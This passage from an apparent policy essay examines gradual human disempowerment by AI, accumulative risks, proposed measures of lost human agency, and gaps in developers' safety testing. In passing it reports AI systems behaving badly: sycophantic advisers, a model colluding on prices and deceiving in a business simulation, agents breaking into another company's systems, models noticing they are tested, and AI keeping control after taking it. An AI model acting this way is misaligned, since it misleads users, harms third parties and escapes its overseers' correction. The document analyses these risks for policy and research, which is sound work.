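The argument still holds despite this, since it only requires that institutions get worse once they stop needing people. Another problem, judging by history, is that dependence gives people influence only if they can withhold what the institution needs. Plantation owners depended completely on the labour of enslaved people and treated them atrociously. The loss of human jobs would therefore reduce people's influence most in places where workers and citizens can now strike, resign or refuse to cooperate.

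### When institutions need fewer people

If AI can do most work better or more cheaply than people, people's implicit influence over society weakens. For example, most people live on wages, and their spending gives companies a reason to make what they want. If people lose their wages, companies have less reason to do so.

Citizens could also lose influence over the state. A government that collects most of its taxes from a few AI companies can neglect everyone else without losing much revenue, much as some rulers of oil-rich countries have done. If AI systems also do the policing, the government no longer depends on officers who might refuse an order.

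The argument about culture is that ideas have tended to die out when they ruined the people who held them. If AI produces and spreads most stories and arguments, a harmful idea can survive without healthy, productive people to pass it on.

AI could also make existing problems worse. A media company that earns money from attention already has a reason to publish addictive material, and AI might be better than human editors at finding it.

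One objection is that people would still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to those owners. Even if AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it. Rich owners would also be the main customers for films, news and everything else, so they could still decide which culture makes money.

Suppose an economy produces an income of 100, with 60 paid as wages and 40 going to owners of capital. After full automation it produces 500, all of which goes to owners. People as a group still receive the whole income, which is now five times as large, but a worker who owns no capital has lost their wage and receives nothing. So the objection works fairly well against the claim that everyone loses influence, but it doesn't hold for people without capital unless their government redistributes some of the income.

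In a reply cited by Kulveit and colleagues, the researcher Beren Millidge argues that owning capital won't prevent disempowerment. An owner has real control only if she can tell what her managers are doing and replace them if she disapproves. An owner who can't follow any of her AI systems' decisions is like Christiano's investors, who were wealthy on paper but had no idea what their money did. Her property rights also depend on courts and a government that still care about enforcing them.

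Christiano's investors had dishonest advisers, though. If the AI systems are honest and loyal, an owner doesn't need to follow every decision, just as a patient doesn't need to follow every step of an operation.

### Competition, and advisers who might warn people

Competition gives companies and governments a reason to replace people even when they would rather not. A firm that has a lawyer read every contract takes days to close a deal that its automated rivals close in seconds. In one of Critch's stories, countries face similar pressure. Those with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries either loosen their rules or lose significance. The simulated price wars described earlier show the same kind of pressure on a very small scale.

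Critics reply that a company could automate fully without its owners losing control of it. If its AI were aligned, the company could be as efficient as any rival and still use its profits as its shareholders wish. Competition may force the company to automate, but it isn't clear why it would force the company to act against its owners.

They also doubt that the pressure on leaders is overwhelming. A few countries and a handful of companies lead in AI, and the people in charge deal with each other repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep. Governments can also regulate companies. If alignment works, each leader would have AI advisers that could warn them, truthfully and well in advance, that they were about to lose control.

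A warning doesn't change incentives by itself. The two headphone sellers in the earlier example could both know that exaggerating would leave them worse off and still do it. The advisers would have to supply a way to reach an agreement and check that the others are keeping it. AI might well help with that, and it would be much easier for twenty leaders than for twenty thousand companies.

People would also have to want honest advisers, and experiments by Cheng, Lee and others suggest that many prefer to return to flattering ones. If company directors and government ministers do the same, companies that sell AI advice could earn more by playing down bad news. Honest advisers would still be available, but the people who most needed them might dismiss them as alarmist.

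The case for the advisers therefore depends on developers knowing how to build honest ones, leaders choosing them, and leaders being able to act together on the advice. Technical alignment ensures only the first condition.

### How the losses could compound

When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others as a result. A company that has replaced its staff can spend some of the savings on lobbying for looser rules on automation, which let other companies follow. If those companies also fund most news and entertainment, the public may come to regard the change as normal and stop voting against it. Kulveit and colleagues consider such links essential to their argument, because people who were losing influence in only one area could use their influence in others to win it back, for instance by voting to tax the automated companies.

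Small transfers of decisions from people to AI can add up to a large loss of influence. If, to use an invented figure, 3 percent of the decisions people still make passed to AI each quarter, people would be left with about 30 percent of their original share after ten years (0.97^40 ≈ 0.30).

The table compares this with two variations. In one, losses reinforce one another, so the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points every quarter. In the other, the rate stays at 3 percent, but people take back 1 percent of the decisions they have handed over.

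| Time | Steady rate | Rising rate | Steady rate, with some decisions taken back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| 5 years | 54% | 45% | 58% |
| 10 years | 30% | 13% | 40% |
| 20 years | 9% | Under 1% | 28% |

After one year, these societies are too similar for any survey to distinguish. After twenty years, humans make almost none of the decisions in one society, while in another their share is levelling off at a quarter. The long-run result depends much more on whether people keep the ability to take decisions back than on how fast they hand them over at the start.

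The model gives every decision the same weight, from choosing a brand of printer paper to declaring war. It assumes that the set of decisions is fixed, but people may find new roles as old ones disappear, as they did after earlier waves of automation, and someone has to decide what the AI systems should aim for. It omits elections, strikes and new laws, any of which could reverse years of change at once. It also doesn't distinguish decisions that people have lost from those they have delegated to a system they can still overrule. A minister who stops reading routine permits, for example, may gain influence because she has more time for the budget.

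### Could people take it back?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could end or cripple civilisation, defines permanent disempowerment as a state in which people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence alone does not meet this definition. For example, modern cities depend completely on electricity, but their residents can still vote out the people who regulate the power companies.

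RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), by policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, gives three reasons why people might not recover lost influence. AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back. People might no longer have the skills to use it. Removing AI from thousands of decision-making bodies would also be costly and complicated.

Aligned AI weakens the first of these reasons, since it would presumably step aside when asked. The other two would still apply. If no one alive has run a power grid or judged a tax appeal, taking back control means accepting years of worse service, and voters may refuse. Christiano made a similar point on the podcast AXRP (2021). Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, he said, almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose rolling it back, and most of them would be AI systems.

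Critics answer that researchers should work on sudden dangers first and leave gradual disempowerment for later. In their view, a coup or an AI takeover could succeed before anyone reacts, so people have to prepare in advance. Gradual disempowerment would unfold over years, which would give people time to respond. Partway through, they would understand the problem far better than they do now, and they could use capable AI to help them.

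That is a reasonable way to set priorities if people would recognise the problem in time. Boudreaux doubts that they would, because losing influence might feel like convenience or relief. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same concern about armed forces, where small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until commanders had already ceded their authority. A slow loss of influence gives people time to respond, but they can use that time only if they are measuring the loss.

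### A slow build-up with a sudden end

Gradual disempowerment could happen without any disaster, but other slow harms could end in one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

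Her two paths differ in how the damage starts and spreads. On the decisive path, one extremely capable system causes the damage, affects almost everything, and keeps getting stronger. On the accumulative path, many ordinary AI systems each cause local damage, which spreads through particular links, such as the one between financial markets and public trust. Each disruption leaves society less able to absorb the next.

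She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then deepfakes have polluted public debate, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has removed nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what has happened, and regional conflicts grow into wars. (The figures are part of the story and not forecasts.)

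On this account, the same blackout would do much less damage to a healthier society. A town can get through a week without power if its shops still take cash and its residents believe the mayor. People would see the blackout, but whether the town recovers depends on how much had eroded in the years before it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic supports her claim about how fast a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since economies recovered within a few years.

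She also argues that the complexity of the causes is a reason to monitor them, in response to the objection that nobody could predict how they interact. She proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI development, and a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, roughly as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

Existing misuse tests would cover part of her scenario, because a model that can't help with a cyberattack can't help cause the blackout. They wouldn't measure how well society would cope with a blackout. More broadly, she argues that researchers usually treat social harms, such as misinformation and discrimination, separately from existential ones. If social harms can weaken a society enough for an ordinary shock to destroy it, treating them separately misses part of the danger.

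### How likely is it, and would it be so bad?

One critic of Kulveit and colleagues guesses that a world in which everybody loses influence even though developers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The critic's reasoning is that Kulveit and colleagues explain why governments and companies might stop caring about ordinary citizens, but say much less about how presidents and chief executives would lose control of AI systems that do what they are told.

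The best objection to the whole argument is probably that a small group of people would keep their influence. Even so, a few hundred people holding all the influence would be a disaster for everyone else, and it could happen slowly, through markets and lobbying, without a coup. For the other eight billion people, this might feel much the same as humans losing influence altogether. The difference matters for policy because someone could, in principle, still hold a small group to account.

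The critic finds one other version plausible. AI systems might be aligned well enough that they never try to seize power, but not well enough to represent people's interests faithfully. Competition could then spread them everywhere. This partial alignment might not last, because people would use AI to work on alignment. Sufficiently well-aligned systems would help fix the remaining faults. If the systems were misaligned enough to sabotage the work instead, the problem would become ordinary misalignment.

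Another objection is that handing decisions to AI might be good. People are often selfish, badly informed and tired. If an aligned system would set interest rates or allocate kidneys better than a committee, keeping the committee in charge to preserve human influence would waste money and lead to avoidable deaths.

But a ten-year-old will grow up and take over, and his parents are expected to prepare him for it. Whether delegation is harmless seems to depend on whether people can still judge the results and change their minds. Some people will also value governing themselves even when they do it badly. Kulveit and colleagues don't oppose all delegation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* lists, as one of their research priorities, distinguishing AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces their influence.

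### Attempts to measure it

That distinction is hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of human labour and capital. For culture, they suggest tracking the proportion of widely consumed content produced mainly by AI, and for the state, the complexity of laws, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. The website *Tracking AI Influence* now gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society.

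*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, points out that such figures measure how much people use AI, not whether it leaves them with less control. If AI writes all of a company's code, the programmers may have lost their influence, or they may be building things they could never have built before.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they get to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. These measures are more relevant but still ambiguous. If a benefits office overrides 10 percent of an AI system's recommendations in the first year and 2 percent in the third, the system may have improved, or the staff may have stopped checking its recommendations.

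The forum post proposes sending overseers cases they ought to reject, which could separate the two explanations. If the office plants 50 wrong recommendations each year and the staff catch 45 in the first year but only 15 in the third, they are rubber-stamping. A reader replied that this test would miss institutional failures, such as staff who spot an error but keep quiet for fear of being held liable.

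*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) contains the most developed proposal. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a question if they agree. The paper proposes tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and who belongs to them.

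People can lose influence over a committee faster than they lose seats on it. Suppose a planning committee has five members and decides by majority vote, so any three members can settle a question. There are ten possible groups of three, and if all five members are people, all ten groups consist entirely of people. If AI systems replace two members, only one of the ten groups does, so people can decide without AI only if all three of them agree. If an AI system replaces a third member, the three AI systems can form a majority on their own, and the two remaining people can't decide anything without AI support.

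Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. People can also lose influence through disenfranchisement, when an organisation removes them from a decision. The third route is agenda control, in which people keep all the votes but AI decides which options they see. If an AI system shortlists three of forty planning applications, and five people then vote on the shortlist, a count of votes would show full human control.

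They define the end point of the process as a single smallest coalition that decides everything. Either a small group of people or a group of AI systems could fit that definition, so the measure might also detect the concentration of power that critics expect. *The AI Power Disparity Index* addresses this concentration directly, proposing to combine several indicators of how much power different groups, such as developers and the people their systems affect, have over AI.

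Other measures concern individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the study of disempowerment in Claude conversations described earlier, also grades how much users rely on the AI. Users with the mildest reliance treat it as one tool among many, while those further up the scale struggle to function without it. Adding up these grades across conversations wouldn't show whether a parliament or a market still responds to people.

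*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a mathematical index for one person with an AI adviser:

disempowerment = value attainable alone - expected value with the adviser

Both values are based on the person's original goals. If she could have reached 100 alone and can expect 80 after years of following the AI's advice, the index is 20. A helpful adviser lowers the index and can make it negative. The index compares outcomes instead of counting how often she uses AI, which avoids the problem with adoption figures. But it is hard to observe what she would have achieved alone, and the paper defers the case in which the adviser gradually changes what she wants.

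None of these measures is known to inform any decision to release a model. Moon and Boudreaux write that existing evaluations assess capabilities, safety and alignment but not structural effects on human decision-making. That fits METR's comparison of twelve safety frameworks, none of which listed the weakening of institutions as a threat model.

RAND is developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits, which companies or governments could run on each new model to estimate how it would affect human decision-making in a given setting. An audit would need details of that setting, because a model that is harmless as a committee's secretary could determine the committee's decisions if it served as the sixth member. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. These requirements would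 bind the court or ministry that uses the model, but the developer could still release it.

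## Are serious harms being missed? The case for broader coverage

RAND's proposed agency audits would add another kind of harm to those developers test for. Whether such additions are worthwhile depends partly on how much the present tests miss. The case for broader testing rests on three premises:

1. Some structural or cumulative harms could be as severe as the harms developers already test for.
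2. Present evaluations would not reveal them.
3. Early results would change decisions that are hard to reverse later.

The argument needs all three. Nobody needs a new test for a harm that is too small to matter or that existing tests already catch, and a result that changes no decision only makes the system card longer. (All three could be true and broader testing might still cost too much, which is a separate question.)

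### Could a slow harm be as bad as a bioweapon?

Tobacco shows that a harm can be negligible in each use and still be severe in total. No single cigarette does measurable damage, but smoking kills millions of people a year, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires only thousands of deaths. AI may turn out to be nothing like tobacco.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues put systemic risks in a separate category, which includes effects on jobs and on people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. They expect AI to automate a wide range of cognitive tasks. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the job losses, while others expect much lower employment and wages.

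The evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed so far. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* summarises early findings that demand has fallen for easily replaced work, such as writing and translation, and risen for skills such as machine-learning programming. Newer research found no significant effect on overall employment, though junior software engineers and customer service agents may be faring worse.

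In a hypothetical case, if two million junior workers each earned $15,000 a year less for ten years because of AI, they would lose $300 billion, which is on the scale of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But much of that money would go to other people through lower prices or higher profits, and the economy as a whole might gain. Whether this counts as severe harm depends on whether one subtracts other people's gains from the workers' losses.

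Harm to people's autonomy is harder to express in deaths or dollars. According to Computer Weekly, the 2026 report warns that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and memory and encourage automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests one way this reliance could kill people, since doctors who get worse at finding growths will miss some cancers.

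None of this proves that a slow catastrophe is coming, but developers already test for other harms without such proof. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Developers were testing for it anyway, which was sensible because models were getting better at working autonomously. They also test for biological misuse, though no large AI-assisted biological attack has happened.

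Threat models for slow harms are less detailed, though. OpenAI can name five stages of a biological attack and test models on each, but nobody has an equally definite list of the stages by which a society loses its judgement. Slow harms could plausibly be as severe as a bioweapon, but it is therefore much less clear whether they are as likely to reach that severity. Critics of gradual disempowerment doubt that its worst outcomes are likely.

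### What developers report testing

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the dangerous-capability tests that eight developers reported for leading models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek's R1. The comparison covers four areas, and most of the models date from 2025.

| Area | Developers that reported testing, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical risks | 5 |
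| Cybersecurity | 5 |
| Autonomous AI research | 3 |
| Scheming and misalignment | 4 |

No row covers markets, loss of skill or the weakening of institutions. But the institute chose the rows, so developers may have tested for harms it didn't list. Some of the misalignment tests are also relevant to slow harms. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI tested for sycophancy, and Anthropic also checked its model for attempts to steer users towards certain views.

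The comparison also shows that testing is uneven within the usual areas. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud reported no tests in any of the four areas. Meta said it had checked whether Llama 4 could help people carry out biological or chemical attacks, but it didn't publish its methods. Someone with a limited safety budget might reasonably want these companies to run the standard tests before anyone designs new ones.

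### Public benchmarks have the opposite imbalance

Counting the questions in public benchmarks gives almost the opposite result. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's Code of Practice. The model's labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. The researchers then worked out how many questions were relevant to each of the Code's four named risks.

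| Risk named in the Code | Share of benchmark questions |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 0.4% |

By this count, there are about fifty times as many questions about manipulation as about weapons, although OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and kept biological and chemical weapons.

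The figure for manipulation is misleading, because more than half of it comes from 104,640 questions on hallucination, a model's tendency to present false information as fact. Most of these are ordinary exam questions, and the researchers counted a wrong answer as a hallucination, although getting a chemistry question wrong isn't manipulation. Another 56,249 questions concern discriminatory bias. Only 642, about a third of one percent, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. The total may also count some questions twice, since one question can have several labels.

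The figures for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, by contrast, understate how much testing is done. Developers usually test for these dangers with specialised and often confidential evaluations, which the study left out. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that tests the public can't see don't help to hold companies accountable.

Their more useful finding for structural harm is that none of the 194,955 questions tested whether a model colludes with other AI systems or gets into conflict with them, although the Code lists both tendencies. This isn't surprising, because questions put to one model can hardly show how several models behave together. Simulations such as Vending-Bench Arena can show this, and the Code's list gives European regulators a basis for asking developers to run them.

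### What developers publish about social effects

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) carried out the first large audit of what developers publish about their models' social effects. They examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects, with 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result without much explanation, and 3 for an evaluation that readers could fully understand.

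Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap is probably due to how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies by subject, so a study found under "bias" was almost certain to discuss it in detail. A developer's report covers a whole model and received a zero for every subject it left out. Even so, the developers' average is below the score for a vague mention.

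The table shows the average scores of four large developers for some of the subjects. "Moderation labour" covers the working conditions of people who label data and review harmful content.

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content, such as hate speech | Environmental cost | Moderation labour | Average of all seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
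| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

Reporting on bias and environmental cost has declined. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its first two generations of Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for the most recent release in the audit. Across all developers, the average score for environmental cost fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. The average for bias has fallen less steadily. It rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, partly because each quarter covers only a few models from different companies.

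Environmental impact is a cumulative harm because the small amount of electricity each answer uses adds up over billions of answers. Reuel and colleagues point out that developers can report this impact, because they used to. The decline in reporting therefore probably has more to do with incentives than with difficulty in measuring the harm.

The researchers interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said bias wasn't a priority and the political climate led the company to downplay it. The same person said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Others cited a shortage of good methods and of researchers to apply them. Sensitive content gets more attention, apparently because business customers worry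 that a toxic answer will damage their reputation.

Ten interviews are too few to represent the industry, but they support Maynard's claim that companies are less likely to track a harm if tracking it puts them at a disadvantage.

The audit measured what developers published, and a developer may test for a harm without reporting it. Reuel and colleagues also excluded effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality, jobs and the concentration of authority. They chose subjects that developers control and can often assess without knowing how customers will use a model. A developer could therefore score 3 on every subject without checking whether its model weakens users' skills or starts price wars.

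### Tests that already cover some of these harms

A few evaluations do address slow or structural harms. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) tested 22 models and covers 94 kinds of risk, including the loss of human agency, in which people depend on AI so much that they get worse at thinking critically and making their own decisions. The paper classes this as a catastrophic or existential risk, along with self-replication and power-seeking. Each model responded to written scenarios, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were unsafe.

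The table compares the rates of unsafe answers for seven of the models.

| Model | Loss of control and power-seeking | Loss of human agency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 41% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 69% |
| Grok-4 | 3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 10% | 91% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 93% | 96% |

Eighteen of the 22 models gave unsafe answers on human agency more than two thirds of the time, though several of them did well on loss of control. A developer that tested Grok-4 only for power-seeking would have found almost nothing wrong and missed its 90 percent failure rate on human agency, which the benchmark's designers consider just as serious. This is fairly good evidence that the usual tests can miss a problem that testers know how to test for.

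How serious the problem is depends on what GPT-4o counted as unsafe. If passing required encouraging users to think for themselves, an ordinary direct answer might fail, even though many users would prefer it. A written scenario also can't show whether anyone becomes dependent.

Broader tests sometimes find few unsafe answers. The same benchmark covers environmental harm, including destructive fishing and AI's own energy use. Without jailbreak attempts, no model gave unsafe answers to more than about 11 percent of these questions, and most did so for less than 2 percent.

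*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, includes collusion on its test list as one of seven areas of risk. But the laboratory defines the term narrowly. In the updated edition, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe collusion as several AI agents using deception, such as impersonation, to obtain money or information illegally. That would not cover two pricing agents that keep prices high without communicating. The update added tests in five areas, but not for collusion.

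The update does include a test of gradual change in the agents themselves. Liu and colleagues studied agents that build up memories and tools as they work, and others that took part in Moltbook, an online community for AI agents. They found that agents could pick up unsafe shortcuts from their own memories, and that reminders to be safe gave only superficial protection. Taking part in Moltbook didn't seem to make the agents less safe. A developer could use such tests to check whether an agent that behaves well on its first day still does after weeks of work, though the tests don't cover the people who work with it.

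The UK's AI Security Institute has gone further in studying people. It supported the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which included a follow-up survey after five to ten months. A public institute doesn't have to finish its research before a company's launch date, so it is better placed than a developer to run studies this long. The institute's support also shows that public evaluators can look beyond weapons and cyberattacks.

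### A test can exist and still miss the harm

A new test may not predict what happens after a model is released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap". According to a summary of Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, benchmarks are too limited to reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Prediction is even harder when a model can tell that it is being tested.

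This gap also affects the tests that developers already run. For example, benchmark scores in biology did not reliably predict what novices could do in a laboratory. Researchers could check that link with an eight-week trial, but checking whether a benchmark for human agency predicts dependence might take years.

Detecting slow harms can also require very large tests. In the earlier example, a chatbot's financial advice costs users an average of two cents per answer. If the whole loss comes from one answer in 50,000 that costs somebody $1,000, a tester who reads 1,000 answers has only a 2 percent chance of seeing one. The chance rises to 63 percent with 50,000 answers and reaches 95 percent with about 150,000. A developer can simulate that many conversations, but can find the harm only if its AI judge recognises the costly answers.

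On the other hand, if every answer costs its user two cents, a larger sample won't help testers who judge each answer separately, because they could read all 150,000 answers and approve every one. To detect the harm, they would have to compare the finances of people who use the chatbot with those of similar people who don't.

Current evaluations are therefore likely to miss harms that appear only in the combined effect of many interactions, such as lost skills, tacit collusion and weakened institutions. They are better at catching harms that leave traces in a conversation, including flattery, encouragement of dependence and price-fixing by email. Developers often already have tests for those harms but no published rule requiring them to act on the results.

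### Which decisions are hard to reverse?

Releasing a model is one of the easier decisions to reverse. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update after three days. Decisions that other people make because of a model can be much harder to undo. A translation agency that hires no junior translators for ten years will have none to promote to senior positions, and it may not be able to hire senior translators from its competitors. This is one reason to pay attention to early signs of trouble for junior workers, even while overall employment looks stable.

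A calculation shows why it matters whether a harm is reversible. Suppose a developer wants to give a companion chatbot long-term memory. Waiting a year to make the feature safe would lose 10 units of value. Releasing it now has a 5 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 5 units, less than the loss from waiting, so the developer releases it.

Now suppose that a test flags 80 percent of harmful features and 10 percent of harmless ones. If it flags this one, the probability of harm becomes

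(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

The expected harm is then about 30, so the developer should wait. On average, the test reduces the expected loss from 5 to 2.35, before counting the cost of running the test.

If the developer could later undo four fifths of the harm, the damage would be only 20. Even after a warning, the expected harm would be about 6, which is less than the loss from waiting. The developer would release the feature whatever the test result, so the test would be useless for this decision.

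The test also has to be reasonably accurate. If it flagged half of all harmless features instead of a tenth, a warning would raise the probability of permanent harm to only about 8 percent, and the developer would again go ahead. Broader testing is therefore most useful when a harm is hard to undo and a test can distinguish it fairly well from harmless change.

### Have such results ever delayed a release?

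The calculation assumes that developers act on what they learn, but their record with harms that have no published threshold is not encouraging. OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with "mixed" results on usage policy, wellbeing and bias. It also released Claude Opus 4.6 after finding price collusion and deception in a business simulation. Each decision may have been right, but the results did not delay any of these launches.

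OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception. The company's formal thresholds concern capabilities, but much of its worry at the time was about models exceeding the limits it had set. So a developer can delay a model for reasons other than a capability score. However, misalignment was already one of the field's two main concerns, and OpenAI acted after its agents had broken into another company's systems.

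In the GPT-4o case, too, users had to complain before OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a launch. A slow harm may never produce such a visible event. It might appear only as a small change in an annual survey, and a company can easily decide to watch that change for another year. Early measurements would be most useful in this situation, but it is also where developers have so far had the least reason to act on them.

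Results can still matter even if they don't delay anything. After the GPT-4o episode, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5 less sycophantic. People outside the companies can also use the results. A hospital that knew a tool tended to weaken its doctors' skills could schedule regular sessions without it, and a school could choose a chatbot that explains its answers.

This kind of influence depends on developers continuing to measure a harm and publish their findings. Meta's reports on bias became vaguer within a few years, and environmental figures nearly disappeared from the industry's reports. Developers can easily drop a test that no law or customer requires, especially once its results become embarrassing.

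## Cost, measurement and responsibility: the case for a narrow list

Every test a developer adds takes people, computing power and time from the tests it already runs. Someone can therefore defend a narrow list without claiming that slow harms are small, by showing that testers have more urgent work, that testing a model is a poor way to find such harms, or that somebody else should look for them.

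### Too few testers

Skilled evaluators are scarce. METR had about 35 employees in 2026, up from 20 two years earlier, when Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it. It was offering salaries of up to $503,000 and still struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the problem was talent, not money.

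Testers are short of time as well. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some describe getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share a single connection to it and quickly reach its usage limit. Test materials can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a harder cybersecurity test would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. He would be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

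Some of the dangers on the short list have already happened. OpenAI's agents have attacked a real company, and GPT-6 Astra has broken through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system. A team that moved two people from cyber tests to studying lonely chatbot users would be neglecting an obvious danger for one that may never become severe.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal takes the same reasoning further. It argues that people could do terrible damage with AI, but that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards. It compares the alarming incidents to test flights, which push a prototype until something fails, and argues that they have drawn attention away from misuse. On this view, scarcity is a reason to make the list even shorter. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Hugging Face attack harmed a company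 that had no part in the test.

A shortage of evaluators is a good reason not to give them more work, but a weaker reason not to test for more kinds of harm, because different tests can draw on different experts. A psychologist who studies dependence would not otherwise be running cybersecurity tests. These two kinds of work compete mainly for engineers, computing power and early access to the model.

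The value of another week also depends on how much testing has already been done. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 10 percent chance of a biological ability that would cause 1,000 units of harm. One more week of testing would cut the chance of missing it from 10 percent to 9. If the developer always acts on a warning, that week prevents

0.10 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1 unit of harm

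on average. Suppose the model also has a 10 percent chance of slowly causing its users 100 units of harm, and nobody has looked for this. A first week of testing might cut the chance of missing it from 100 percent to 80, and so prevent

0.10 × 0.20 × 100 = 2 units of harm.

The neglected harm is a tenth as large as the biological one, but a week spent testing for it does twice as much good as a week spent on biology. If the developer would ignore half of the warnings about the neglected harm, the two weeks do equal good. If it would ignore nearly all of them, the testers should stay with biology. Such warnings have seldom delayed a release, so this last case is a serious possibility.

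### Sudden harm first

A test before release may be the last chance to stop a harm that happens all at once, but a slow harm leaves more chances in the months that follow. Suppose two models would each kill 1,000 people, one in a single week and the other evenly over ten years. If testers miss both dangers, the first model kills all 1,000 people, while a remedy could still save 900 of the second model's victims if somebody notices the harm after a year. A developer that can test for only one of these dangers should choose the first.

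That seems right as a rule for ordering tests before release. But the 900 survive only if somebody notices after a year and can act at once. If a harm doubles every year, takes two years to show up in statistics and needs another year of argument before anyone agrees on a remedy, it will be eight times its original size when the remedy starts.

Noticing a decline also requires a record of how things were before. Researchers could measure the apparent decline among the Polish endoscopists because they had results from the months before the AI system arrived. A school that waits five years to ask whether chatbots have weakened its pupils' writing may have no pupils left who learned to write without one. Collecting sample essays now, while such pupils remain, would cost very little.

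If developers use their previous model or a rival's model as the baseline, total risk can rise without anyone detecting it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic. If a developer accepts any model that raises a harm by no more than 5 percent, and each new model raises it by 3 percent, then every model passes. After 20 releases the harm has grown by 81 percent (1.03^20 ≈ 1.81). OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids this problem, but only for the harms that OpenAI tracks.

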